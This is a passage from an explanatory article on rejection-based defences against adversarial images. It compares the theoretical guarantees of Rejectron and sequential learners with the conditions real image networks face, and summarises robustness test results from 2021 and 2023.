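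If the penalty for abstaining is more than 0.5, the best rule narrows the band to between −0.5 and 0.5. Nobody ends up inside the band, but it deters unqualified people with scores below −0.5 from pretending, and the loss is 0.125. A badly chosen rule can still do harm. If the penalty is 0.8 and the decision-maker abstains on everything between −2 and 2, the loss is 0.60.

The example assumes that the decision-maker knows how far people can move their scores. It also assumes that people want to be accepted and gain nothing from an abstention, which leaves out attackers who want to force rejections.

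### Assumptions that image networks fail to meet

These proofs make assumptions much more favourable to the defender than the conditions real detectors face, so they are compatible with those detectors' failures. They are also compatible with Tramèr's equivalence between detection and classification, which applies to a rejection rule that stays fixed while the attacker searches, whereas Rejectron chooses its reject region after the attack.

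The proofs for Rejectron and the sequential learners require the true labelling rule to belong to a known, simple family. Nobody has such a family for recognising pandas from pixels. The networks people use often have millions of adjustable weights, and their VC dimension generally grows with that number. With a VC dimension of one million, Goldwasser and colleagues' bound stays above 100%, and so guarantees nothing, until there are about 53 million training examples, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

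Networks often learn much better than their VC dimension suggests, so the bound may be too pessimistic. But Rejectron can fail with very flexible families, because a network that can fit almost any labels could agree with h on every training image and disagree with it on every test image, including the clean ones. Rejectron would then reject the whole test set. Step 2 also requires finding the best rule in the family, which network training isn't guaranteed to do.

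Image labels aren't perfectly consistent either. The photograph labelled "alp", for example, could equally have been labelled "ski". The best sequential guarantees also require knowing the exact distribution of ordinary inputs, which nobody knows for photographs.

The timing differs too, since the detectors in the 2017 retest used rules fixed before they saw the test inputs. A website that scans each day's uploads overnight could choose its reject region after seeing them, but a car approaching a sign can't wait for a batch. The sequential learners answer immediately, but they need correct labels afterwards, which few deployed systems receive.

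Finally, the guarantees allow the learner to reject every attacked input without penalty, however harmless the change.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested URejectron with a ResNet18 network on traffic signs and found that it both accepted misclassified images and rejected images needlessly. It worked as intended against PGD images, but images from the Carlini–Wagner attack got through and caused many errors, even though the attack was static. URejectron also rejected all the clean signs after a slight increase in brightness, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly. The test used the simplified version from the letter experiment, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that little of the guarantee holds in practice.

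Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, had more success by bringing back a perturbation budget. They adapt the classifier to the test inputs and reject any input close to a change of label, as in Tramèr's converse. In theory, this combination can withstand changes three times as large as adapting alone can, if the algorithm finds a suitable classifier, which it may not. Their practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. They count a rejection as an error only if the attacker left the image unchanged, so the 73.9% may be too high if their attacks seldom tried leaving it unchanged.
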